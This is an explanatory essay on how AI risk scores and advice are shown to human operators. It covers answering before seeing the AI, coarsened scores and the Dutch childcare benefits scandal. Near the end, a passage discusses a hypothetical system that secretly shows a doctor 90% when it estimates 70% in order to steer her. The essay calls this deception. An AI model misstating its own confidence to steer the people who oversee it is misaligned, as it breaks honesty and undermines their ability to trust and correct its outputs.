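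The laboratory should also keep some facts from the examiner altogether, such as whether the suspect has confessed. A confession is relevant to a jury, but it has no bearing on whether two prints match. Whether a fact should count therefore depends on the question the operator has to answer. If the confession sways the examiner towards finding a match, the jury may mistake the confession and the match for independent evidence.

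Computer searches introduce another source of bias because they rank their candidates. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues tested the effect of rank in 2012 by adding prepared lists to the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners. The examiners received 3,680 lists and made 55,200 comparisons, without knowing that the researchers had moved the matching print up or down. The position of the matching print affected how often examiners missed it. When they wrongly declared a match, the wrong print was more likely to be near the top, even if the right one was further down the same list. This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from real casework, and people who know they are in an experiment may take more care.

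Evidence on faces comes mostly from volunteers. In 2020, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 people to rate how alike two faces were, and told some of them that a computer or a person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels shifted the ratings, whether they were attributed to a computer or a person. People distinguished matching from non-matching pairs equally well with or without a label, but the label changed how similar two faces had to look before people called them a match. In a later simulation of police searches, volunteers compared a photograph of a perpetrator with three candidates, each of whom had a randomly assigned confidence score. They tended to think the candidate with the highest score looked most like the perpetrator. These experiments do not establish how strongly a score would sway a trained face examiner.

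A laboratory could shuffle the list and hide the scores until the examiner has recorded a view on each candidate. This would take longer, because a good search program usually puts the true match near the top, and an examiner who starts there will find it sooner. The rank is also evidence, unlike the suspect's race, so discarding it would lose information. Delaying it preserves the information, but the examiner has to judge the whole list before she can use it. That may be reasonable in a murder case with 15 candidates, but less so in a benefits office with 585 flags.

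### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Any operator who receives advice from an AI system can follow the same order, recording her own answer before she sees the system's and then making a final decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021) made the idea prominent in research on AI advice. The paper calls such methods cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for techniques that make a doctor stop and think before settling on a diagnosis.

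The study's 199 participants chose substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. One group had to choose before seeing the suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third had to ask for it. Taken together, these groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The finding supports making people think before they accept advice, but it does not show that answering first in particular caused the improvement.

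A 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of order. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays, and those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first made them trust the advice less without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

If that result is general, the best order depends on whether the AI is more accurate than the operator. An operator who sticks to her first answer will lose accuracy if she does worse than the AI and gain it if she does better. An office that does not know how accurate its system is on its own cases cannot tell which order is better.

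*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4, a large language model. The doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's diagnosis and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference works, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare its reasoning with the doctor's, and the doctor could question it.

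Doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 85% on average, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's output first scored about nine points higher, and that difference was significant. The AI alone scored 87% to 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and doctors without it scored 75%.

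These results fit the idea that agreeing with a more accurate adviser helps. They provide little evidence about protection against a bad one, because the researchers never made the AI less accurate. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI, so some of their improvement to 82% might have come from looking at the case again. The trial had no group that took a second look without the AI.

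The order also affected the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but it seems not to have done so. In a sample of 29 cases from this group, the AI's own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had gone first, its list contained all three of the diagnoses that a doctor had given for the same case only 3% of the time. Answering first kept the doctor from anchoring on the AI's answer, but because the AI then anchored on hers, its agreement was weaker evidence that she was right than she might have thought. Designers can prevent this fairly easily by having the system store its answer before it receives the operator's.

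### When the AI fails

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Without prompting, just one physician in eight remarked that the AI had become less reliable, and even a direct question brought the share up to no more than 37.5%.

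One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Neely reports that this did not improve their performance. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

It is surprising that the physicians who answered first did worse in the last block. If 0% reliability means that the AI was wrong every time, every correct answer in that block contradicted it. Answering first made the veterinary radiologists less inclined to agree with the AI, and the same tendency should have helped the physicians most when the AI was always wrong.

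The physicians' first answers may have been poor, because in the last block the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. If the mismatch misled physicians before they saw the AI's answer, recording an answer may have committed them to a mistake. An AI that made the same mistake would then have seemed to confirm it. A physician who saw the AI's answer first might have noticed that it did not fit what she heard. The gap could also be due to chance, because each group was small and Neely gives no margin of error.

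The physicians' first answers would help to separate these explanations, but Neely's account gives only the final figures. If the physicians were right 52% of the time before seeing the AI's output, the AI did not lower the group's accuracy. If their accuracy fell from 70% to 52%, the output led them to abandon correct answers even though they had written them down.

Neely acknowledges that the trial also has limits. It tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A gradual decline in accuracy might be harder to notice, or it might give operators time to learn when to distrust the system.

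The results differ partly because the studies addressed different questions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked whether lay people would follow fewer wrong suggestions, and found that they did. Everett and colleagues measured doctors' overall scores with an AI that was usually right, and found no clear advantage for either order. In the heart-sound trial, answering first gave no protection when the AI failed completely. None of the studies followed operators through months of routine work, in which people who must record a first answer on every case may start to enter whatever is quickest.

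Apart from its effect on accuracy, answering first gives an office a record of what its operators thought before the system influenced them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's output, and made them worse in 12. An office that kept such records and later learned the true outcomes could count how often its system corrected an operator and how often it misled one. It could also follow Neely's advice and plant known errors among the cases to see how many its reviewers catch.

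An office need not require a first answer on every claim. It could require one on a random sample, large enough to detect a change in how operators use the system, and show operators the score immediately on the rest. Either way, operators need the file, not just a flag, to form a first answer.

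## Whether a coarser score leads to better decisions

Even when an officer has the whole file and has formed her own view, the office must decide whether to show her the exact score or a coarser one, which gives her less information about the claim.

Coarsening an accurate score into bands can improve decisions only if the people who receive the exact score would misuse it. Anyone who has the exact score can work out which band it falls in, and can act on the band alone if that would lead to a better decision. More information therefore never makes decisions worse for an ideal reasoner, who gives every piece of evidence its proper weight.

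### An officer who gives the score too little weight

In an invented example, a bank's system scores every loan applicant as having a 30%, 55% or 90% chance of repaying. The scores are calibrated and equally common. The bank wants as many correct decisions as possible, so its officer should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay. But she also has a hunch, which is always that the applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, so it contains no information. She averages the score with the hunch and approves if the result is above 50%.

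| Score | Her estimate | Her decision | Chance that she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | Refuse | 70% |
| 55% | 47.5% | Refuse | 45% |
| 90% | 65% | Approve | 90% |

Her accuracy is the average of the last column, 68.3%. Her mistake is to refuse the middle group.

Now the bank replaces the scores of 55% and 90% with a single message, "above threshold", and tells her that 72.5% of these applicants repay. She estimates a 56.25% chance of repayment for each of them, so she approves them all. She is right about 55% of the applicants who scored 55%, and her overall accuracy rises to 71.7%, the best that anyone could achieve with these scores. The applicants who scored 90% raise the average enough for her to approve those who scored 55%, and she would have approved the higher-scoring group anyway.

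The bank has told her nothing false, but the gain depends on which groups it pools. If it pooled the 30% and 55% groups instead, their average would be 42.5%, so she would refuse both and her accuracy would stay at 68.3%.

Coarsening does harm if the officer weighs evidence properly and has relevant information that the system lacks. Suppose she interviews every applicant and correctly identifies 75% of those who will repay and 75% of those who won't, whatever their score. With exact scores, she should follow the interview for applicants at 30% and 55% but approve everyone at 90%, because even those who interview badly have a 75% chance of repaying. Her accuracy is then 80%. If the bank pools the top two groups, an applicant above the threshold who interviews badly has only a 47% chance of repaying, as far as she can tell, so she refuses. She therefore turns away applicants at 90% whom she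 would have approved with exact scores, and her accuracy falls to 75%.

### Loan specialists with a yes/no signal

Real loan officers can behave much like the one with the hunch. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to judge real applications to the lender Home Credit. The researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time. Each application showed the loan size, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their current job. Specialists earned ten cents for each correct decision, whether they approved or refused. An AI model trained on data on 300,000 applicants estimated each applicant's chance of repayment.

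Every specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order:

| What the specialist saw beside the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

The yes/no signal at 50% did better than the exact score by four percentage points and better than no AI by six. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the applications, its advantage over the exact score shrank to 2.9 points but remained statistically significant. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with this signal than with the exact score. The exact score was not significantly better than no AI.

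To see why, Dreyfuss and Hoong compared the specialists' final decisions with the estimates most of them had given before seeing the AI's output. Specialists who saw the exact score relied too heavily on their own reading of the application. Those told only that the score was above 50% were moved more than they would have been by a score of 51%, because the score could also have been 90% or 100%. But those whose own estimate was below about 40% or above about 90% still tended to go by that estimate.

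The researchers chose 50% on theoretical grounds. They show that the best single threshold is usually close to the score at which someone who had only the score would switch from refusing to approving. This holds if moving the threshold slightly would not much change who follows the signal, and if the cases where people follow it are similar to the rest. If correct approvals and correct refusals are equally rewarded, the switch comes at 50%. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should switch at 80%.

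The main limit of the experiment is that the AI had all the information the specialists had, and more. Once its score was known, the specialists' own opinions did not help to predict repayment, so overruling the AI lowered their accuracy on average. A specialist who always followed the AI would have been right 82% of the time, and the best signal closed only about a third of the gap between that figure and the specialists' accuracy with the exact score. In such a setting, the best display is the one that gets people to follow the AI most often. The experiment can't show how a yes/no signal would affect the decisions of an officer who has interviewed the applicant. Dreyfuss and Hoong write that they are running further experiments in which people have private information.

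The benefit also varied between people. Men gained 4.8 points and women 1.4 when they moved from the exact score to the signal at 50%. A statistical model fitted to the results predicts a further gain of 2.5 points if each specialist received the threshold that suited them best, which would differ from 50% for 45% of them. Letting specialists choose might not achieve this. When the researchers offered a choice, 69 specialists took the exact score, 45 a yes/no signal and 35 no AI, and half of those who had done best with a yes/no signal preferred the exact score.

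### Fact-checkers with information of their own

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants could search the web for information that the AI, which had no internet access, didn't have. The participants were American adults, recruited online, who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Beside each statement they saw a calibrated estimate, from the language model GPT-4o, of the probability that it was true. In the first stage of the study, they reported using outside sources for 64% of statements.

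The researchers' method relies on a function V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an estimated probability x that it is true. Researchers can measure V by showing people exact estimates and recording how often they are right at each one. If accuracy depends only on the probability shown, they can then predict how accurate people would be with a coarser display, without testing it.

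A display that pools two scores replaces both with their average. People's accuracy changes from the average of V at the two scores to V at the average score. If V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve, pooling can't improve accuracy. If the curve jumps or bulges upwards somewhere, pooling may help. For the loan officer with the hunch, V is 45% at a score of 55% and 90% at a score of 90%, an average of 67.5%. Pooling gives a score of 72.5%, where V is 72.5%, so her accuracy rises. This is possible because her curve jumps at 60%, the score at which she starts to approve, and so is not convex.

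In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each. They were correct about 62% of the time when the AI's estimate was 50%, and more often as the estimate approached 0% or 100%. Accuracy was about 73% at an estimate of 24%, 64% at 57% and 79% at 81%. The curve of accuracy against the AI's estimate was approximately convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity.

On these figures, pooling can make people less accurate. If 42% of statements had an estimate of 24% and the rest had 81%, people who saw the exact estimates would be right about 76% of the time. If the display instead showed the average, 57%, beside every statement, they would be right 64% of the time.

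In the second stage, new participants made 80,000 judgements under five policies:

| Who decides, and what people see | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three estimates | 72.5% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
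| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with the exact estimate | 74.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues call the policy with three estimates "Stoplight", after displays in red, yellow and green, but participants saw 24%, 57% or 81%, without colours. These participants did as well as those who saw the exact estimate, since the difference of 0.2 points is well within chance. This is because V is nearly straight within each of the three bands, and along a straight line the average of V equals V at the average. Coarsening the estimate therefore did almost no harm, though it brought no clear gain either.

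This is useful to an office that wants to coarsen its scores for privacy or speed. But participants who saw 24% knew what their band meant, while an officer who sees only "amber" has to guess what it means and may guess badly.

The participants misused the exact estimates too. Whenever the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better simply to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Participants rated some statements as certainly false, yet 29% of these were true. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. So the fact that people underweight a score does not prove that they need a coarser one. That depends on whether their errors change the shape of the curve enough for pooling to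 improve decisions.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the probability at 50%. In this experiment, the drop in effort affected their accuracy too little to matter. If it had made them much less accurate, withholding precise estimates might have led to better decisions by making them work harder.

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on coarsening, but a calculation by Agarwal and colleagues partly reconciles them. They found that a yes/no signal would be the best display if the only goal were to make their participants follow the AI. For the loan specialists, following the AI was the same as being accurate. For the fact-checkers it was not, because people were right 62% of the time on statements where the AI's estimate was 50%, which is no better than a guess. A yes/no signal seems to be effective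 at getting operators to follow the AI, which improves decisions only where the operator has little to add. However, the studies also differed in the people, the task and the number of messages, so the operators' own information may not account for the whole difference.

### The same calculation with a stronger AI

GPT-4o was a leading model when the participants did their work in 2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced its estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on 5,000 of the statements. With web search, the new model was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The researchers predict that people who saw its exact estimates would be right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% with GPT-4o's estimates on the same statements. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7% accuracy.

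If this is right, a better model makes the exact estimate much more valuable, but people still lose more than three points by disagreeing with it. The researchers did not run a new experiment with people. They assumed that someone who sees 95% from GPT-5.6 Sol would respond as participants in 2024 responded to 95% from GPT-4o. People may have come to trust such models more since then.

GPT-4o could not search the web, so its errors were largely unrelated to those of people who could. If a model and a person both search the web, they may read the same page and make the same mistake. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that V may then no longer predict accuracy, because the source of an estimate matters as well as how high it is.

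### Counting the same evidence twice

People who see the same evidence as an AI may count it twice, an error that economists call correlation neglect. For example, a loan applicant might be as likely to repay as to default before anyone reads the file. The file contains a poor credit history of a kind three times as common among people who default, so the officer puts the chance of repayment at 25%. The AI uses the same history and also a savings record of a kind four times as common among people who repay. Together these make the odds four to three in the applicant's favour, so the AI correctly gives a score of 57%.

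The officer should adopt this score, because it already takes account of everything she knows. If she treats it as independent of her own opinion, she counts the bad credit history a second time. The odds of repayment fall to four to nine, a probability of 31%, and she refuses. A yes/no signal could prevent this refusal. If applicants above the threshold repay 80% of the time on average, their odds are four to one. After she counts the credit history, the odds are four to three, and she approves. But the signal corrects her error by overstating this applicant's odds. It would also overstate the odds for an applicant whose payslip she had good reason to think was forged.

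Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this error mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. In their model, the benefit of seeing the AI's output equals the value of the information that is new to the person, minus the loss from her mistakes in combining it with what she knows.

A numerical case based on their model shows how an informative AI can do harm. An officer estimates an applicant's future income from 20 independent and equally informative facts. One AI uses four facts, of which she already knows three. Another uses 12, of which she knows nine. The overlap is 75% in both cases. The table gives the average squared error of the estimate, on a scale where one fact alone would give an error of 1,000:

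| | AI with 4 facts | AI with 12 facts |
|---|---|---|
| The officer without the AI | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| The officer with the AI, counting each fact once | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| The officer with the AI, counting shared facts twice | 52.1 | 48.8 |

The weaker AI offers one new fact and leads her to count three old ones twice, so she would do better without it. The stronger AI offers three new facts, which is just enough to outweigh the double counting.

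Amin and colleagues find that when overlap is low, even a weak AI helps people who make this error. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, but a strong enough one improves them. When overlap is high, either the person or the AI always does better alone than the two do together. Overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, if it keeps drawing on the same kinds of source. An office may therefore gain less from buying a better model than from giving the model records that the officer can't read herself.

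The model assumes that people neglect correlation and does not show how many do. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their specialists separately for correlation neglect, and the results did not predict who gained from coarse signals. Specialists with a stronger general tendency to underweight the AI gained more. Double counting remains a plausible reason for misusing scores, but the loan experiment does not establish that it is the cause.

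### What a calibrated score leaves out

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead an officer who has other information about a case, because calibration describes the average case with that score. The cases she doubts may be far from average.

Suppose a loan officer sees two groups of applicants, one with a score of 60% and the other with 80%. She has doubts about half of the 60% group, usually because they have changed jobs recently. Of these, 55% repay, compared with 65% of the rest. She has doubts about a quarter of the 80% group, usually because a payslip looks forged. Only 35% of these repay, compared with 95% of the rest. Both scores are calibrated, since 60% and 80% of the groups repay overall. But when she has doubts, she should approve the applicant with the lower score and refuse the one with the higher score.

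Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez showed in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that this problem can arise even for a rational operator. She would naturally trust a prediction more when the AI is more confident, but with some calibrated systems that is the wrong policy. They propose aligning the AI's confidence with the operator's, in effect by checking calibration separately for cases she is sure about and cases she doubts. An office can do this only if it records her view before she sees the score, which is another reason to collect first answers on at least a sample of cases.

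Coarsening the score would not solve this problem. If the bank labelled both groups "above 50%", the officer could no longer tell an applicant at 60% from one at 80%, and she still wouldn't know what the label meant for the people she doubted.

### Showing the score only where it helps

An office can vary what it displays from case to case. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when to show an operator additional information, such as an AI's prediction. For each kind of case, the office estimates how often operators err without the information and with it. The value of the information is the first rate minus the second. The office shows the information only where this value is positive, and if it can do so in only some of those cases, it starts with those where the value is highest.

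In a benefits office with three equally common kinds of claim, the figures might look like this:

| Kind of claimant | Errors without the score | Errors with the score | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Student | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Pensioner | 5% | 8% | −3 points |

Officers would make errors in 18.3% of claims if they never saw the score and 15.3% if they always saw it. If the office hid it only for pensioners, the rate would fall to 14.3%. Even if the office could show the score for only a third of claims, choosing those of the self-employed would bring the rate down to 15.0%, slightly lower than if it always showed the score.

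The rule depends only on facts that the officer can already see, such as whether the claimant is a pensioner, so a missing score gives her no clue about what the score was. If an office hid only low scores, officers would soon learn that a missing score meant low risk.

To apply the rule, an office needs data on how people decide with the information and without it. Giacchetta and colleagues have at least two people judge each case, one with the information and one without, and train a model on their mistakes. The model describes the average operator and may not suit a particular one. If the model is wrong about where the information helps, the office may show the information in cases where it does harm.

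In two studies with volunteers, the learned rule did as well as, or better than, letting people choose when to see the information, depending on the task. The researchers suggest its advantage may have been limited because people were less inclined to follow advice that appeared automatically than advice they had asked for.

### Setting the flag for the right decision

The benefits office in the earlier examples flags every claim that scores above 5%. That could be a sensible threshold for opening an investigation if a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as an investigation. But a flag is a poor reason to refuse a claim, because only about 15% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. In the loan experiment, yes/no signals set at the wrong points for the decision (30% and 70%) led to decisions no better than those made without AI.

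A flag is most likely to improve the officer's decisions if it marks the point where the right decision changes, if she tends to give the score too little weight, and if she knows little that the system doesn't. An officer who sorts hundreds of claims using the same records the system has read may meet these conditions. An officer who telephones landlords and interviews claimants probably doesn't meet them, so she should have the exact score or a few bands with their probabilities.

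The office can test this by showing officers the exact score on a random half of claims and a flag or a band on the rest, then comparing their decisions with what investigators later establish. It would have to investigate a random sample of the claims officers pay as well as those they refuse, or it would not discover the frauds they missed. If the flag leads to better decisions, it does so by making officers follow a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold is making much of the decision for them.

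## The case for showing operators the evidence

The main argument for showing operators the evidence is that it can give them a reason to overrule the system. For example, a fraud officer who reads the file on a flagged claim may find that the rent seems to exceed the claimant's income only because the claimant entered the yearly rent instead of the monthly rent. If she sees only a score of 60%, she has to rely on a hunch to reject that score, and officers who reject scores on hunches tend to make poor decisions.

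### Why a score is hard to check

The research laboratory of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, has examined this difficulty. Barot (2024), in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, divides the operator's task into understanding an output and evaluating it. To understand a score of 60%, the officer needs to know the scale and the threshold, which her office can teach her in an afternoon. To evaluate the score, Barot argues, she would in most cases have to repeat the inference behind it. Nobody can do that by hand for a model that uses hundreds of variables. The officer can make her own estimate from the file, but if she arrives at 20%, she cannot know from the difference alone which figure is wrong.

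People do not always defer to a number they can't check. In a 1999 study by Goodwin and Fildes that Barot describes, people who received marketing forecasts mostly ignored reliable ones. When they tried to improve on a forecast, they did no better than the system.

An officer can still use a score to decide which cases to check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a scheme for the main American food benefit in which a model ranks cases by the probability of a payment error. The model doesn't identify the error, so reviewers have to examine the case to find out whether anything needs correcting.

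The benefits office has 100 claims that score 60%, of which 40 are honest. Suppose that 20 of those 40 score so high only because of a mistake anyone could find in the file, such as one involving the yearly rent. An officer who sees only the score cannot identify them. If she can open the file, she can clear those 20, leaving 80 claims, of which 60 are fraudulent.

### Formal and real authority

An operator can make the final decision and still lack control over it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their economic model, a subordinate proposes a project and his boss may always overrule him. The more effort she makes, the more likely she is to learn what each project is worth, in which case she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she accepts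 his proposal, because a project she picked blindly might be worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

If the subordinate always has a proposal, the boss's expected benefit is EB + (1 − E)αB, before subtracting the cost of her effort. B is the value to her of the best project, and α is the average share of that value she gets from the subordinate's favourite.

The same formula can describe a fraud officer and her software. If she has time to investigate one claim in ten, E is 0.1, and the system has real authority over the other 90%, even though she signs every decision. If the office hides the files from her, E falls to zero. How much this matters depends on α. If a perfect decision is worth 100, investigating half the claims instead of none raises the average from 95 to 97.5 with a good system (α = 0.95) and from 60 to 80 with a poor one (α = 0.6).

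In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who rubber-stamps is acting sensibly, given how little she knows. Telling operators to be more critical will therefore achieve little unless they also get information and the time to use it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift control to subordinates, and a benefits office with a backlog has both.

The comparison with software fails in one respect. In the model, a boss can gain from knowing less, because a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects. Software doesn't need this encouragement, so an office can't use that argument to justify withholding information from its officer.

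### One final act or many questions

The form of the operator's role matters as well as her information. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the theory of computation to distinguish three roles:

| Role | What the person can do | Route planner example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine finish, or stop it | Accept or reject one route |
| Endpoint action | Answer one question at the end, and the answer becomes the output | Choose among several routes |
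| Involved interaction | Answer questions along the way that change what the machine does next | Set the destination, the stops and the type of road in turn |

A question counts only if different answers can lead to different outcomes. In principle, a machine could replace 20 yes/no questions with a single choice at the end, but the list of options would have 2²⁰ entries, or more than a million. That is too many for a person to compare, even one who could answer the 20 questions.

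A fraud officer who chooses "pay" or "refuse" after seeing a flag performs an endpoint action. But if she has no grounds for choosing "pay", she will behave like a monitor who never stops the machine. The classification describes what she has the power to change, and she may know too little to use much of that power. Chiodo and colleagues see this shift towards monitoring in the case of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company whose scores the EU's highest court treated as decisions in themselves.

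Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction, in which the person and the machine exchange work repeatedly. For example, a benefits system could ask an officer whether a claimant's rent is monthly, then whether the claimant's brother still lives at the address, and recalculate after each answer. The officer would learn from the questions what the result depends on. But Chiodo and colleagues also warn of an "unavoidable" trade-off: the more often person and machine exchange work, the harder it becomes to tell which of them caused a bad outcome.

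"Unavoidable" seems too strong. If the office records the answers, an auditor can rerun the software with one answer changed and see whether the outcome changes. This won't resolve every case, since the new answer might lead to a question the officer wasn't asked at the time.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between April 2013 and July 2020, the Dutch Tax Authority used a machine-learning model to assess the risk of error or fraud in applications for childcare benefit. The software determined which signals indicated a risk, and it gave people on low incomes higher scores, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). Amnesty International researchers found that one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. The model also adapted to experience,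 and Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes the result as a discriminatory loop that flagged foreigners more often.

When the system flagged someone, a civil servant who was not told why the score was high had to review the application by hand. If she had read "low income, not a Dutch citizen", she might have asked what either had to do with fraud. With only the score, she could still search the application for faults, and the high score gave her reason to expect some.

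Parents knew even less than the officials did. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authority asked them for more proof that they were entitled to the benefit, but refused to say which information it thought was false or what evidence was missing. Even an official who wanted to help could not have told them why the system had selected them.

Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, gives an estimate of 26,000 people whom the authority wrongly treated as deliberate frauds. Many fell into financial ruin, and some families broke up. The scandal became public in 2018, and Mark Rutte's government resigned over it in January 2021. That December the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, according to a Politico article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

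Compensation is unfinished. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government web statement, reports that about 69,000 people applied and that the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The true number of victims is probably lower. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report in the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. Subtracting them leaves about 23,000, fairly close to Bouwmeester's figure. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, has since warned that the government will miss its target for the end of 2027 unless the work speeds up.

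Showing officials the reasons for a score would not have prevented all this. According to the Politico article, an audit found that the tax authorities had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance", so some officials might have considered foreign nationality a good reason for suspicion. BTW Media reports that a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 blamed all three branches of the state, because politicians pressed for tougher enforcement, the law left officials little discretion, and judges upheld harsh results. But if the screen had shown the reasons, every official who reviewed a flagged file would have learned that nationality affected the score, and any of them could have objected. Amnesty reports that even members of parliament and oversight bodies could not obtain meaningful information about how the model worked.

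### Steering by threshold or adjusted score

The Dutch authority admitted that since at least March 2016 it had used income as a risk indicator "with variable threshold values". Whoever set those values helped determine which families officials would investigate, but the officials could not see that influence from the score.

Designers sometimes deliberately prevent operators from setting their own risk thresholds. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a tool for predicting whether children in care can successfully return to their families. The tool's developers chose three thresholds that sort cases into four levels of risk, partly to stop staff from applying their own cut-offs, which could vary from person to person. Children in similar situations may then get more similar treatment, but the developers have also taken over part of the judgement about how much risk is too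 much.

Altering the score itself steers the operator more directly. In *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, Cen, Siderius and colleagues imagine a doctor who tends to avoid surgery. A system estimates a 70% risk that her patient will get worse without an operation. The alternative is a strict diet and exercise regime, which most patients fail to keep up. The system shows her 90% because it has learned that her patients keep declining surgery.

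Showing the doctor 90% when the system estimated 70% is deception, even if it is well meant. A defender could say that she ends up with the right belief, because if she habitually takes 20 points off the system's scores, 90% leaves her at 70%, whereas the honest figure would leave her at 50%. But this works only while she doesn't know about it. Once she finds out, she may subtract another 20 points or stop trusting the scores. Her patient, who doesn't discount them, may hear "90%" and conclude that diet and exercise are hopeless.

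Adjusting scores to offset a doctor's bias is also fragile. Cen and colleagues point out that if the doctor reads a new study and changes her habits, the system will keep correcting a bias she no longer has until it adapts. Two doctors whose systems adjust scores in opposite directions will also form different ideas of how dangerous the same symptoms are.

An office can steer an operator by coarsening a score without telling her anything false. "Above 50%" is true of every case that carries the label, and the office can tell its officers exactly how it assigns the label. In the loan experiment, a yes/no signal improved decisions even though the specialists knew what it meant. A reasonable test is whether a display would still work if the operator knew how the office produced it. A coarse signal can pass this test, unlike a secretly inflated score. An office could still choose a threshold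 for bad reasons, such as a wish to refuse more claims, but an officer who asks about the threshold can get a true answer. If an officer tends to discount scores, the office can also tell her so.

Training may be the one good use for a display that misstates the system's certainty. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They practised with the output of a model that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, and a third saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous". In a later test without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated, mainly because its members claimed near-certainty less often. Their accuracy did not improve more than that of the other groups. An office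 could use such a display for training, and say so, but not for live claims.

### Explanations and errors

An office that accepts the case against showing operators only a score might have its system explain the score. In experiments, explanations have mostly made people agree with the system more often, with little sign that they catch more of its errors. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations led people to accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, describes another 2021 study, in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Recommendations with a brief justification did not improve their performance overall, and when the recommendation was wrong, they did worse than clinicians who had no recommendation.

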